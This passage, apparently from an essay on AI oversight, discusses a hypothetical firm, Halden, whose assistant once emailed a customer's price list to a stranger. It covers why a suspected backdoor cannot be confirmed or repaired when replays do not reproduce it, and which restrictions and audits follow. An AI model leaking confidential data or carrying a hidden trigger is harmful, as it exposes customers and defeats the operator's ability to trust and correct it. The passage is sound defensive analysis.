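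Now suppose Halden has seen the bad behaviour, but nobody knows what caused it. Once in eight months, the assistant emailed a customer's price list to a stranger. Halden has a full log, but 200 replays all produce good answers. The supplier could train the model never to send price lists, or plant and remove harmless backdoors, as Bouger and colleagues propose. Halden couldn't tell whether either repair had worked, because it couldn't make the model fail before the repair.

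Waiting to see whether the model leaks again would not quickly show whether a repair had worked. If such leaks happen at random about once every eight months, an unrepaired model has a 69% chance of going three months without one, and a 5% chance of going two years.

The model therefore can't meet the first two conditions, and Halden should not let it send email again. Halden can give that job to a model with a different base, after the usual checks. The old model can still draft replies for a clerk to send, as long as ordinary software blocks its access to the price lists. Halden should keep a copy of the model's files and the log of the leak, so that an auditor can search them at the review using any methods developed since. The restrictions stay unless the auditor finds a trigger, in which case Halden can begin the repair and testing it would have done in the first case.
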